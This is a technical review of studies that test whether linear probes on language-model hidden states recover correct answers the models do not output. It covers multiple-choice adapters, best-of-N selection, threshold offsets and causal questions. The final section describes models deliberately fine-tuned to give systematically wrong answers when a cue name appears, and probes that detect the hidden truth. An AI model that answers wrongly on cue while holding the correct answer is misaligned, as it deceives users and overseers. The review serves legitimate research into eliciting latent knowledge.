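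The earlier layers mattered more on HellaSwag, where they supplied 2.1 of the 5.0 points gained. Chételat and colleagues didn't train a probe on any single intermediate layer, so their results don't show which layers helped. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares probes trained on individual layers of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, using a dataset called Truth. The best layer was always 64% to 80% of the way through the network. With 100,000 labels, the probe on that layer had an error 0.018 to 0.085 lower than the probe on the last layer.

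On MMLU, the gain was 0.2 points, well within the 95% margin of ±0.7. A logistic regression on the last hidden state scored 65.9%, eight points below the model, either because it was badly fitted or because the training questions differed from the test questions.

The probe improved the CosmosQA score by 1.9 points, but a regression on the logits alone improved it by 1.3. Fine-tuning improved it by 12.4 points. Either fine-tuning taught the model something new, or it used information that the frozen model had but didn't represent at the last position in a form the probe could read.

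Chételat and colleagues found that InnerThoughts helped most on datasets where the model's two leading answers had similar probabilities. This could help a deployer decide where to try a probe, but the pattern is based on only six datasets, and one of them, AQuA, also had by far the most room for improvement.

### Near-copies in the AQuA data

The largest gain in the table is on AQuA, the dataset with the most questionable split. Chételat and colleagues randomly split the public training file into 68,226 problems for training, 14,620 for validation and 14,621 for testing, to get a larger test set than the official one, which has 254 problems. The three parts add up to 97,467, the size Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AQUA-RAT* lists for that file.

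The file contains many near-copies. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017, *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*) built the dataset from 34,202 exam-style problems. They showed crowdworkers five of these at a time and asked them to write a problem similar to one of the five, which produced another 70,318. Some workers changed little more than the numbers. To protect the official test and validation sets, Ling and colleagues removed about 3,070 training problems that closely matched test or validation problems, or six for every held-out problem.

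A random split of the training file has no such protection. If a test problem has r near-copies in the file, and 70% of the file goes to training, the chance that at least one copy ends up there is

1 − 0.3^r

This is 70% for one copy, 91% for two and 99.9% for six.

It's unclear how much these copies helped the probe. Workers had to write a problem with a different answer from the original, so memorising the numerical answer wouldn't work. But the probe predicts a letter, and a worker who changed only the numbers may have left the correct option under the same letter. The wrong options could also reveal the answer if they look less plausible.

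A classifier trained on the text alone would test both possibilities. Keeping each family of near-copies on one side of the train-test split, as Villuri and colleagues did with their logical structures, would remove the first. We can't settle the matter from the fine-tuned model's 48.5%, because the same copies were available during fine-tuning.

### Probe-KD and the test of usefulness

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, use probes for knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model normally learns from the answer probabilities of a larger "teacher". Their method, Probe-KD, trains a probe on the teacher's hidden states, then trains the student on the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's own.

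The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered with five worked examples in its prompt. The probes read the last position's states from all 28 layers. The nonlinear probe passed them through 512 hidden units and had about 53 million parameters, roughly 200 times as many as the InnerThoughts network. The table shows accuracy in percent before any student was involved. The two ARC datasets contain school science questions.

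| Dataset | Teacher | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 44.7 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.7 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

On AQuA, low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) raised the teacher's score to 52.3%, slightly above either probe's. On MMLU, the linear probe did worse than the teacher. MMLU has no standard training set, so Brown and Russell trained on about 2,200 questions from an auxiliary collection, and a probe fitted to those may not work as well on the test questions.

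The nonlinear probe's 5.6-point lead on AQuA may not be reliable. Brown and Russell don't state how many problems they tested. If they used the official test set of 254, the lead amounts to about 14 problems, and each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points.

Because the teacher and the probe answered the same problems, the uncertainty of the gap depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If that share is d, the standard error of the gap is

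√((d − 0.056²) / 254)

The lead is significant at the 5% level only if the two methods disagree on fewer than about 21% of the problems. Two methods that each miss about half the problems could easily disagree more often than that. The probe scores two points below the fine-tuned teacher, a difference of about five problems, which is too small for the test to rank them.

Brown and Russell also address the concern that a powerful probe may learn the task itself. They reply that for distillation it doesn't matter whether the probe memorises or extracts information from the model, as long as its labels produce better students, which is right if a better student is the only goal.

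But the probe needed correct labels to train, and the student could learn from those directly. Across the four datasets, students trained on the probe's probabilities averaged 46.3%, above the 44.1% for ordinary distillation from the teacher's probabilities but slightly below the 46.7% for students trained only on the correct labels. Probe-KD might do better if the probe labelled additional questions that have no known answers, but these results don't test that.

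The reply also doesn't support the paper's claims about what the teacher knows. Brown and Russell argue that because the probe never sees the question, it could beat the teacher only if the hidden states allowed it to recover the correct answer. However, hidden states also encode the question, so a large nonlinear probe may do part of the computation itself. Without a control task, a last-layer probe or a regression on the logits, the 5.6 points can't be divided among the possible causes.

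### Trained probes against prompted models

In other studies, the model must answer according to categories that the researchers have just invented. *Structured but Silent* asks what a user's request would require of an AI agent, and labels it in three ways:

- Source: whether the necessary information is available already or must come from outside.
- Transformation: whether the task needs any processing, such as arithmetic or ranking.
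- World effect: whether the request would change anything, such as a booking or a file.

The correct labels for a request to work out an 18% tip on a stated bill and add the total to an expense report are that it needs no outside information, needs processing, and changes something. An answer counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

The study trained the probes and text-only classifiers on the same 1,600 labelled requests. The models instead received written definitions and four labelled examples, then wrote out their labels. The table shows accuracy on 920 test requests.

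| Model | Four-shot prompting | Best text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.7 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 86.0 | 94.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4 | 86.0 | 92.5 |

The probes beat the prompted models by 25 to 38 points. A classifier that counts words and short runs of characters, and has no access to any of the models, also beat the prompted models, by 17 to 32 points. This accounts for 65% to 83% of the probes' lead, depending on the model. Hidden states added the other 6.5 to 8.8 points.

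The categories also follow conventions that are easier to learn from many examples. A request to find a hotel doesn't count as changing anything, even if the user obviously plans to book one. Finding the birthplace of whoever currently holds an office counts as needing no processing, although it takes two steps. The probe could learn these conventions from 1,600 cases, while the model had to apply them from a description.

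The four examples in the prompt may have made the task harder for Llama. They cover only four of the eight possible combinations, and three of them have the label "external" for source. Llama also trailed the probe most on source, scoring 78.8% against 97.3%, compared with 98.0% against 99.2% on world effect. A bias towards "external" could explain part of the source gap. Fitting a threshold to the model's logit margin would show how much, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

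The probes' advantage over text classifiers grew on the 220 misleadingly worded requests. The probes got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time, and the text classifiers did so at most 39% of the time. The study didn't prompt the models on these requests, so it can't show whether the wording would have misled them too.

The results therefore support using a probe to sort requests when labels are available, but they don't show that a model had already assigned a request to the right category and failed to output it. *Structured but Silent* cautions that the models might output the same labels with other prompts or further training.

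The untrained-network control also matters in comparisons with prompting. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had three models classify time series, such as sensor readings, from both the digits and a plot. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Prompting averaged 0.15 to 0.26, and linear probes averaged 0.61 to 0.67. A probe on a network with random weights reached 0.58, so most of the lead over prompting didn't depend on anything the models had learned.

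With digits alone, the untrained network scored 0.57, better than the Llama probe's 0.55. With plots alone, the untrained network scored 0.17, no better than always choosing the most common class, while the trained models' probes scored 0.60 to 0.68. There is therefore good evidence that prompting leaves useful learned features unused for plots, but only weak evidence for digits.

The model's own score can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with ten bare prompts and ten that explained the task. Its accuracy averaged 43.6% with the bare prompts (standard deviation 14.4 points) and 57.0% with the instructions (0.6 points). Linear probes on the hidden states showed only marginal differences between the two kinds of prompt. The choice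 of prompt could therefore change a probe's measured advantage over the model's own answers by about 13 points while hardly affecting the probe itself.

### A cheap adapter and a limit on hidden knowledge

A trained probe can adapt a model to a task with little compute. On average, InnerThoughts achieved 35% of QLoRA's improvement with 16% of its training compute. Excluding AQuA, it achieved 25% with about 15%. About 98% of the probe's compute went to running the model over the training questions to save its hidden states, so training a probe takes very little compute if those states are already saved. Brown and Russell report that this training is more than 35 times faster than fine-tuning, but that speedup also applies only once the hidden states are saved.

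The QLoRA scores may understate what fine-tuning can do, because Chételat and colleagues used the smallest possible rank and only three passes over the data. They also had the model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. A deployer would want to compare the probe with a model that can reason in text, especially on algebra problems.

These comparisons put an upper limit on how much of a probe's gain can be attributed to hidden knowledge. On AQuA, that limit is 10.2 points, the gain that remains after fitting the logits. Near-copies, cues in the answer options and learning from the labels could each account for part of that gain.

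A net gain can understate how often the probe is right and the model is wrong, because it subtracts the cases where the reverse is true. In *Structured but Silent*, the Llama probe alone was right on 29.6% of requests and the prompted model alone on 3.6%, for a net gain of 26.0 points. The 29.6% is the safer upper limit on the share of requests the model could have understood but mislabelled, although a different probe, or one that reads other positions, might detect more.

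## Using a probe to choose among sampled answers

An open-ended question has no fixed list of answers for a probe to choose from, but the model can generate several candidates, sampling at random so that they differ. A probe scores each candidate from the model's hidden states, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Because the probe's input includes hidden states from the answer as well as the question, it needs only two labels, correct and incorrect, regardless of the answer's content.

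This method, called best-of-N sampling, can't return an answer that the model never writes. If each sample has probability p of being correct, all N samples are wrong with probability

(1 − p)^N

If each sampled answer independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that none of 30 samples is correct is 4% when p is 10%, but 97% when p is 0.1%. In the second case, even a perfect probe would rarely have a correct answer to choose.

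### Ranking an answer and producing it

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model rarely produces the correct answer but a probe ranks it first. They asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
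|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | Near 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | Near 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | Near 0 | 0.465 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. The model usually writes "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe gives even its top-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being right, but choosing the best answer depends only on the ranking.

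### How *Inside-Out* defines knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how well a scoring function S ranks the possible answers to a question q. They pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer b:

K_q(S) = share of pairs (a, b) for which S(q, a) > S(q, b)

The Volvo question has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probe orders all eight correctly, so its K is 1. The model's own probabilities order three correctly, for a K of 0.375. The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

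K works like an AUC calculated within one question. An ordinary AUC pools answers to many questions, so a probe can score well by detecting which questions are easy. That doesn't raise K, because K only compares pairs of answers to the same question.

An external scoring function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use its hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

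The experiment compared a linear probe with three external scores:

- the probability of the whole answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to check it

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, which are hard to guess. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B each gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question. Another model graded the answers. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates. To save computation, they used only one phrasing of each question.

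The probe had the highest average K for every combination of model and question type. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking answers than at assigning them a high probability.

### Labels that only the probe received

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with graded answers, using a procedure they call knowledge-aware probing. If they had simply graded whatever the model wrote, most correct answers would have come from questions the model could answer and most wrong ones from questions it couldn't. The probe could then have learned to recognise which questions the model could answer, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

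They therefore trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each of these questions, they used the greedy answer as the correct example and a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature as the incorrect one. They did not test whether this works better than ordinary training. This method could also teach the probe to detect which answer the model prefers, but that would make the probe's rankings resemble the model's own probabilities, so it can't explain why the probe did better than those probabilities.

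The external scores used no labels. Using labels to calibrate their cut-offs wouldn't have changed K, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a classifier trained on labels could have combined the three scores, corrected for answer length or given more weight to the most informative tokens. It would still be external because it would use only the model's output probabilities. Even a regression on the logits of the whole vocabulary would arguably count as external, and it could match a linear probe on the last layer.

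The definition requires the probe to beat every external function, but the experiment tested only three, all untrained. The 40% lead is therefore good evidence that a trained probe ranks answers better than the usual confidence scores. It is unclear how much of the lead comes from the hidden states and how much from the labels the probe was trained on.

### Correct answers that the model never wrote

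For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For some of these, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. Most of these answers are probably much less likely than that, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples only 5% of the time.

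In some cases, the probe may rank the reference answer first because it scores real names above invented ones, without linking the answer to the question. The reference answer is always a real person or organisation, while some of the model's wrong guesses may be invented names. Adding a real but wrong name to the candidates would test this.

The practical gains were smaller. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly when choosing from the 1,000 samples. "Most probable" picks the answer with the highest total probability, and "perfect choice" picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one.

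| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

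The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%, but beat the most probable sample by only 1.4 points. The comparison omits P(True), the best external score in the ranking test, so the probe's lead over the best available alternative could be even smaller.

A large gap in K also didn't mean a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap, but its probe beat the most probable sample by just 0.5 points, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 1.8 points. K depends on the order of every pair of answers, including those far down the list, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer comes first.

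Adding the reference answer to the sampled candidates raised the probe's average score to 32.0%. This shows how much the score might improve if the model sampled better candidates, but the method isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the answer.

### Matching the sampling effort

A probe that chooses among 1,000 answers has an advantage over a single greedy answer even if the model's hidden states add no useful information. Suppose a model gets a maths problem right 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. A majority vote over five samples is right 68% of the time, without a probe or labels. A fair comparison tests all methods on the same samples, and majority vote is the simplest baseline that uses them.

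Majority vote doesn't use the graded answers that the probe is trained on, so a closer comparison to the probe is a score trained on those answers but computed only from the model's output probabilities.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues had already compared a probe with majority vote in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), using 30 samples per question. Their probe read the last token of the answer itself, such as the end of "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital, where correctness was easier to detect than at the end of the full response. The table shows accuracy in percent.

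| Model | Test | Greedy | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 55 | 52 | 57 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 69 | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 89 | 87 | 91 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B, base model | TriviaQA | 63 | 54 | 65 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B, base model | Math | 25 | 36 | 49 | 60 |

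For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, choosing answers with the probe beats greedy decoding by eight points, and majority vote achieves half that gain. On Math, the probe gains 15 points and majority vote only two, so the probe adds much more to what majority vote achieves. For the base model on Math, the probe gains 35 points, but majority vote gains 24 without it. On TriviaQA, the base model's probe does worse than majority vote.

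The probe helps most when the model usually repeats one wrong answer but occasionally gives the right one. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once, and the probe chose "Blaenavon". On TriviaQA questions of this type, the probe was right 53% of the time. Majority vote was never right, but it couldn't have been, because Orgad and colleagues included only questions where one wrong answer made up at least half the samples. Where the model was mostly but not always correct, majority vote scored 99% and the probe 89%.

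The probe was also the only method in the table trained on labels. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets not used to train them, the probes rarely beat a simple score based on the answer's logits, except when the training and test tasks needed similar skills. Anyone deploying a probe would probably need new labels for each kind of task.

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* controls for labels by training the same small scorer on hidden states from every layer and, separately, on logits alone. On the MATH benchmark, averaged over three models and groups of 4, 16 and 64 samples, accuracy was 57.5% with hidden states and 52.8% with logits, compared with an average of 45.7% for a single sampled answer. About 60% of the improvement was therefore available without hidden states, so the other 4.7 points are better evidence of what hidden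 states add than the full gain is.

Untrained scores can choose among sampled answers almost as well as a probe. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a small network on hidden states to choose among eight solutions to each maths problem. They compared it with untrained scores such as the solution's total log-probability, average uncertainty and length. The network did better than the best untrained score in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and did worse in two, with an average lead of only 0.6 points. This comparison favours the untrained scores, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each combination after seeing the results.

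Li and Zhu also trained a text-only network of similar size. With Qwen3-1.7B on the GSM8K maths problems, it chose a correct solution 82.2% of the time, compared with 86.1% to 86.9% for versions that read hidden states. The text-only network was a weak baseline, since the best untrained score reached 83.2%. Villuri and colleagues found that visible features of an answer sometimes perform as well as a probe. Li and Zhu did not include majority vote among their baselines.

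### Whose knowledge the probe detects

Even if a probe beats the output scores in a fair comparison, it may not be detecting anything specific to the model that wrote the answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of a different model reading the same question. On full test sets, the other model's states usually worked about as well.

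One reason is that the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% on maths. When Ashuach and colleagues tested only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths.

These probes read only the question, so they couldn't have chosen between two answers to it. But the same control would work for sampled answers. If a second model reads each question and answer, and a probe on its hidden states chooses just as well, the first model's private knowledge is not needed to explain the gain.

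### Probability on a correct answer that the model doesn't give

Some correct answers are visible in the model's output probabilities even though greedy decoding doesn't return them. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measure this by adding up the probabilities of every first token that could begin an accepted version of the correct answer:

P_mass = Σ P(v), over all first tokens v of the accepted versions

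In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model splits about half the probability among the first tokens of these names, with 0.244 on "Saint", 0.131 on "C" and 0.115 on "St". Greedy decoding picks "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it is the most likely single token at 0.312.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass is at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters on short factual questions. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 41% to 47% in the largest.

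These figures overstate how often the model favoured the correct answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model chose an accepted first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer is "Adam Smith". Both names begin with "Adam", so we can't tell from that token's probability which name the model favoured. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and separately analyse the cases in which the first token was also wrong, which made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors.

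Even in these cases, splitting the probability among different names was rarely the main problem for large models. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the wrong first token typically had about 1.45 times the combined probability of all the correct ones. Grouping different versions of the same answer before choosing corrected only about four of the 170 cases (2.4%), out of 1,659 errors overall.

The wrong first token's probability rose with model size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. It stayed near 0.3 in most of the base models, which suggests that instruction tuning makes larger models put more probability on one answer, whether it is right or wrong.

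Sampling could still help with some of these errors. If the accepted first tokens have a combined probability of 0.2, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 30 samples will begin with one of them. That sample may not finish correctly, but if it does, a probe could choose it. The never-sampled answers in *Inside-Out* are harder to recover, because a probe can recognise them only after they are supplied from another source.

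## Controlled tests of where a correct answer is lost

When a model gets a factual question wrong, as in *Inside-Out*, researchers can't be sure that it ever had the answer, and a probe that picks the right name may be using some other cue. Controlled tests remove much of this doubt. Researchers write problems with known answers, restrict the model to a few possible replies, and measure how much of the answer they can recover at each step between the hidden states and the output. The most thorough example is the logic problems from Villuri and colleagues, where a badly placed threshold causes most of the loss. Researchers using other designs have found larger gaps, but most didn't test the threshold.

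### What the probe detects in the logic problems

Each of the 600 invalid conclusions, or foils, differs from a valid one by a single edit. In 527, the edit reverses a statement, for instance by adding "not". In another 46, it replaces a person or thing with another from the premises, and in the remaining 27, it swaps the parts of a two-part conclusion.

A language model wrote these foils, so the probe might have learned to recognise that model's style. Villuri and colleagues therefore generated 503 more with fixed rules, such as negating the main clause or changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 503 too. The probe had an AUC of 0.994 on the negations and 0.975 on the some-to-all changes, but only 0.76 to 0.81 on substituted names. On 73 foils with almost the same words as the valid conclusion, its AUC was 0.897. Word overlap between the conclusion and the premises gave an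 AUC of 0.759 overall.

The probe may still be detecting how plausible a conclusion sounds rather than whether it follows from the premises. Removing the premises lowered its AUC only from 0.962 to 0.817, and its AUC on negations without premises was 0.933. Holding out whole logical structures doesn't remove this cue. Since reversed statements make up most of the foils, the headline AUC of 0.964 overstates how well the probe detects valid reasoning.

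Role swaps, such as changing "Ann supervises Ben" to "Ben supervises Ann", give better evidence because the edited sentence sounds just as natural. For these foils, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, although there were only 46 such foils.

### How much the threshold explains

The table tracks the verdict in three sizes of Qwen3. The probe's lead is its AUC minus the margin's AUC. Rounding causes the small mismatches.

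| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

In the smallest model, the margins average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so every answer is YES. The best cut-off is a margin of 2.93, where YES gets about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO. Answering NO below this cut-off raises accuracy to 81.0%.

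With its lead of 0.076 in AUC, the probe is right on 89.8% of the problems, compared with 81.0% for the fitted threshold, so it makes only about half as many errors. The threshold accounts for 31.0 of the 39.8 points of accuracy between the model's answers and the probe's, and the other 8.8 need another explanation. One candidate is a slightly misaligned output head. The valid and invalid cases are 75% as far apart along the head's direction as along the probe's.

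By 4B the two directions separate the cases equally well, and the probe adds little. It got 95.0% of the problems right, compared with 93.2% for the model's free-form answers. Villuri and colleagues point out that the probe was right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 problems the model got wrong. But it got only about 22 more problems right than the model overall, so it must have got about 30 wrong that the model got right.

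### Prompts that move the threshold

If the threshold is the main problem, changing the prompt should change the model's accuracy but have little effect on how its margins rank the cases. Villuri and colleagues tested this on five models from three families, using three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, 120 combinations in all.

In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the threshold offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a model whose margins all fall on one side of zero must score 50%. Accuracy also varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC, which is more informative. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a separate threshold to each prompt cut the standard deviation in accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2.

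The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols such as A and B, which made some of the larger models' margins rank the cases backwards. A fitted threshold left accuracy at about 50%. Reversing every answer would work better, but whether the ranking is backwards depends on the order of the options, so knowing when to reverse the answers would require labelled examples for each version of the prompt.

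Worked examples in the prompt have much the same effect as fitting a threshold. With four examples, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUC rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered some of the problems, with a correlation of 0.79 between the old and new rankings. When the model could instead reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, it scored 90.2%, about the same as the probe.

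The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset toward YES of 2.6 standard deviations before instruction tuning. The offset therefore didn't begin with training to please users, though such training could plausibly make a model say YES too often. The base 4B model had almost no offset.

### A maze with no clues in the answer

Villuri and colleagues built a second task to rule out plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and then two up, and the model has to classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

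Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, and Villuri and colleagues conclude that there was essentially no verdict to recover. This shows that their method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. However, on 1,600 independent trials, an uninformative score would have an expected AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.014, so the probe's 0.581 probably reflects a weak signal rather than chance.

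On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than on the logic problems, and the margin beats guessing by less than half as much as the probe does. The paper's claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output logits therefore holds for its logic problems but not for this task.

### When the model writes its own conclusion

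Villuri and colleagues had models write out their own conclusions and found that ten visible features of the answer predicted its correctness at least as well as a probe did. With labels based on keyword matching, the visible features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two strong language models graded the same kind of answers more carefully, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these labels, the visible features beat the probe on Qwen3-4B by about 13 points, and adding the hidden states to them didn't help. Keyword matching partly measures how an answer looks, so a probe can predict such labels without detecting whether the answer is right.

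Even before the model started writing, four measures of the problem's difficulty predicted success on new structures better than any probe did. The hidden states may still contain useful information, but this design can't show it. All these tests use synthetic English problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the small gaps on the logic problems may not carry over to natural questions or larger models.

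### Questions that contradict common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* reports that linear probes were about 50 points more accurate than the models' own answers, and that this gap doesn't shrink as models grow. The test used 80 questions from CLadder, a benchmark on cause and effect, in which the stated facts contradict common sense (in one, smoking prevents lung cancer). Nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters got 35% to 52.5% of these questions right. The probes, trained only on questions that agree with common sense, scored at least 96.9%.

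To find what the probe might be reading, the study pairs each question with a counterfactual version that swaps the cause and the effect. The differences between the hidden states for the two versions define a direction. As controls, the study builds a sham direction in the same way from questions about invented words, and draws other directions at random. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, removing the real direction cut the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions by 96.3%. Removing the sham direction cut it by 31.7%, and removing a random one hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to tell the two versions apart, but it doesn't show that the model uses it to represent the correct answer.

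The study doesn't report an AUC for the output margin, so its results can't distinguish a threshold offset from a misaligned output head. Two of the models answered "Yes" to all 80 questions, which an offset could cause even if the output margin ranked the questions perfectly.

An offset is a poor explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, though, and its margins probably do rank these questions badly. It answered "Yes" to 70% of them, but its balanced accuracy was only 51%. If its margins had an AUC of 0.887, like those of Qwen3-0.6B on the logic problems, and followed bell curves, a cut-off that gave 70% "Yes" answers would produce a balanced accuracy of about 75%.

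The only test of a threshold is a Platt fit, which *Causal Tongue-Tie* dismisses as degenerate because the calibration questions were linearly separable. Separability means that a single cut-off on the margin sorted those questions perfectly, which is what a threshold offset would produce. The fit can't show whether there was an offset, though, because the study judged it by how often the model then answered "Yes" on questions where "Yes" was correct, and any sufficiently low cut-off would pass that test.

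There is also some doubt about what the probe predicts. The paper acknowledges that its label is partly confounded with the format of the question. Reported accuracies such as 99.4% are impossible on 80 items but possible on 160, which suggests that the study scored the probe on both versions of each question and the model on only one. On the commonsense questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4 of 28, which seems very early for a causal judgement. The probe may instead have learned which way round the question was. The random-label control wouldn't reveal this, because it gave both versions of a pair the same label.

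The study's more careful test used six types of question that distinguish direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model both answered all of them correctly. The gap between the two disappeared when the confound was better controlled, although the facts in these questions didn't conflict with common sense in the same way.

The answer format affects accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was right every time when it had to choose between the two causal directions, labelled A and B, but only 17.5% of the time when it had to answer "Yes" or "No". The correct option was always A, but a preference for A can't fully explain the result, because the model chose A less than 40% of the time when A meant "Yes", B meant "No", and A was again correct.

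### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

One way to be sure that a model can produce the right answer but doesn't is to train it to give wrong answers only in certain contexts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For addition problems, for example, Bob's answer is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They did this for eight models and 12 datasets, using a low-rank fine-tune that changed the weights as little as possible.

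The probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, so their training data included no cases where the model's output was deliberately wrong. The table shows AUCs for the correct answer, averaged across all the models. The last column gives the models' own output on Alice's hard questions, as a measure of how well they could do when trained to answer correctly.

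| Dataset | Output for Bob | Best probe for Bob | Output for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Multiplication | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Capital cities | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Average of 11 datasets | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The best probe's average comes from a single method, which sets the probe's direction to the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements. This method recovered a little over half of the difference between Bob's output and Alice's.

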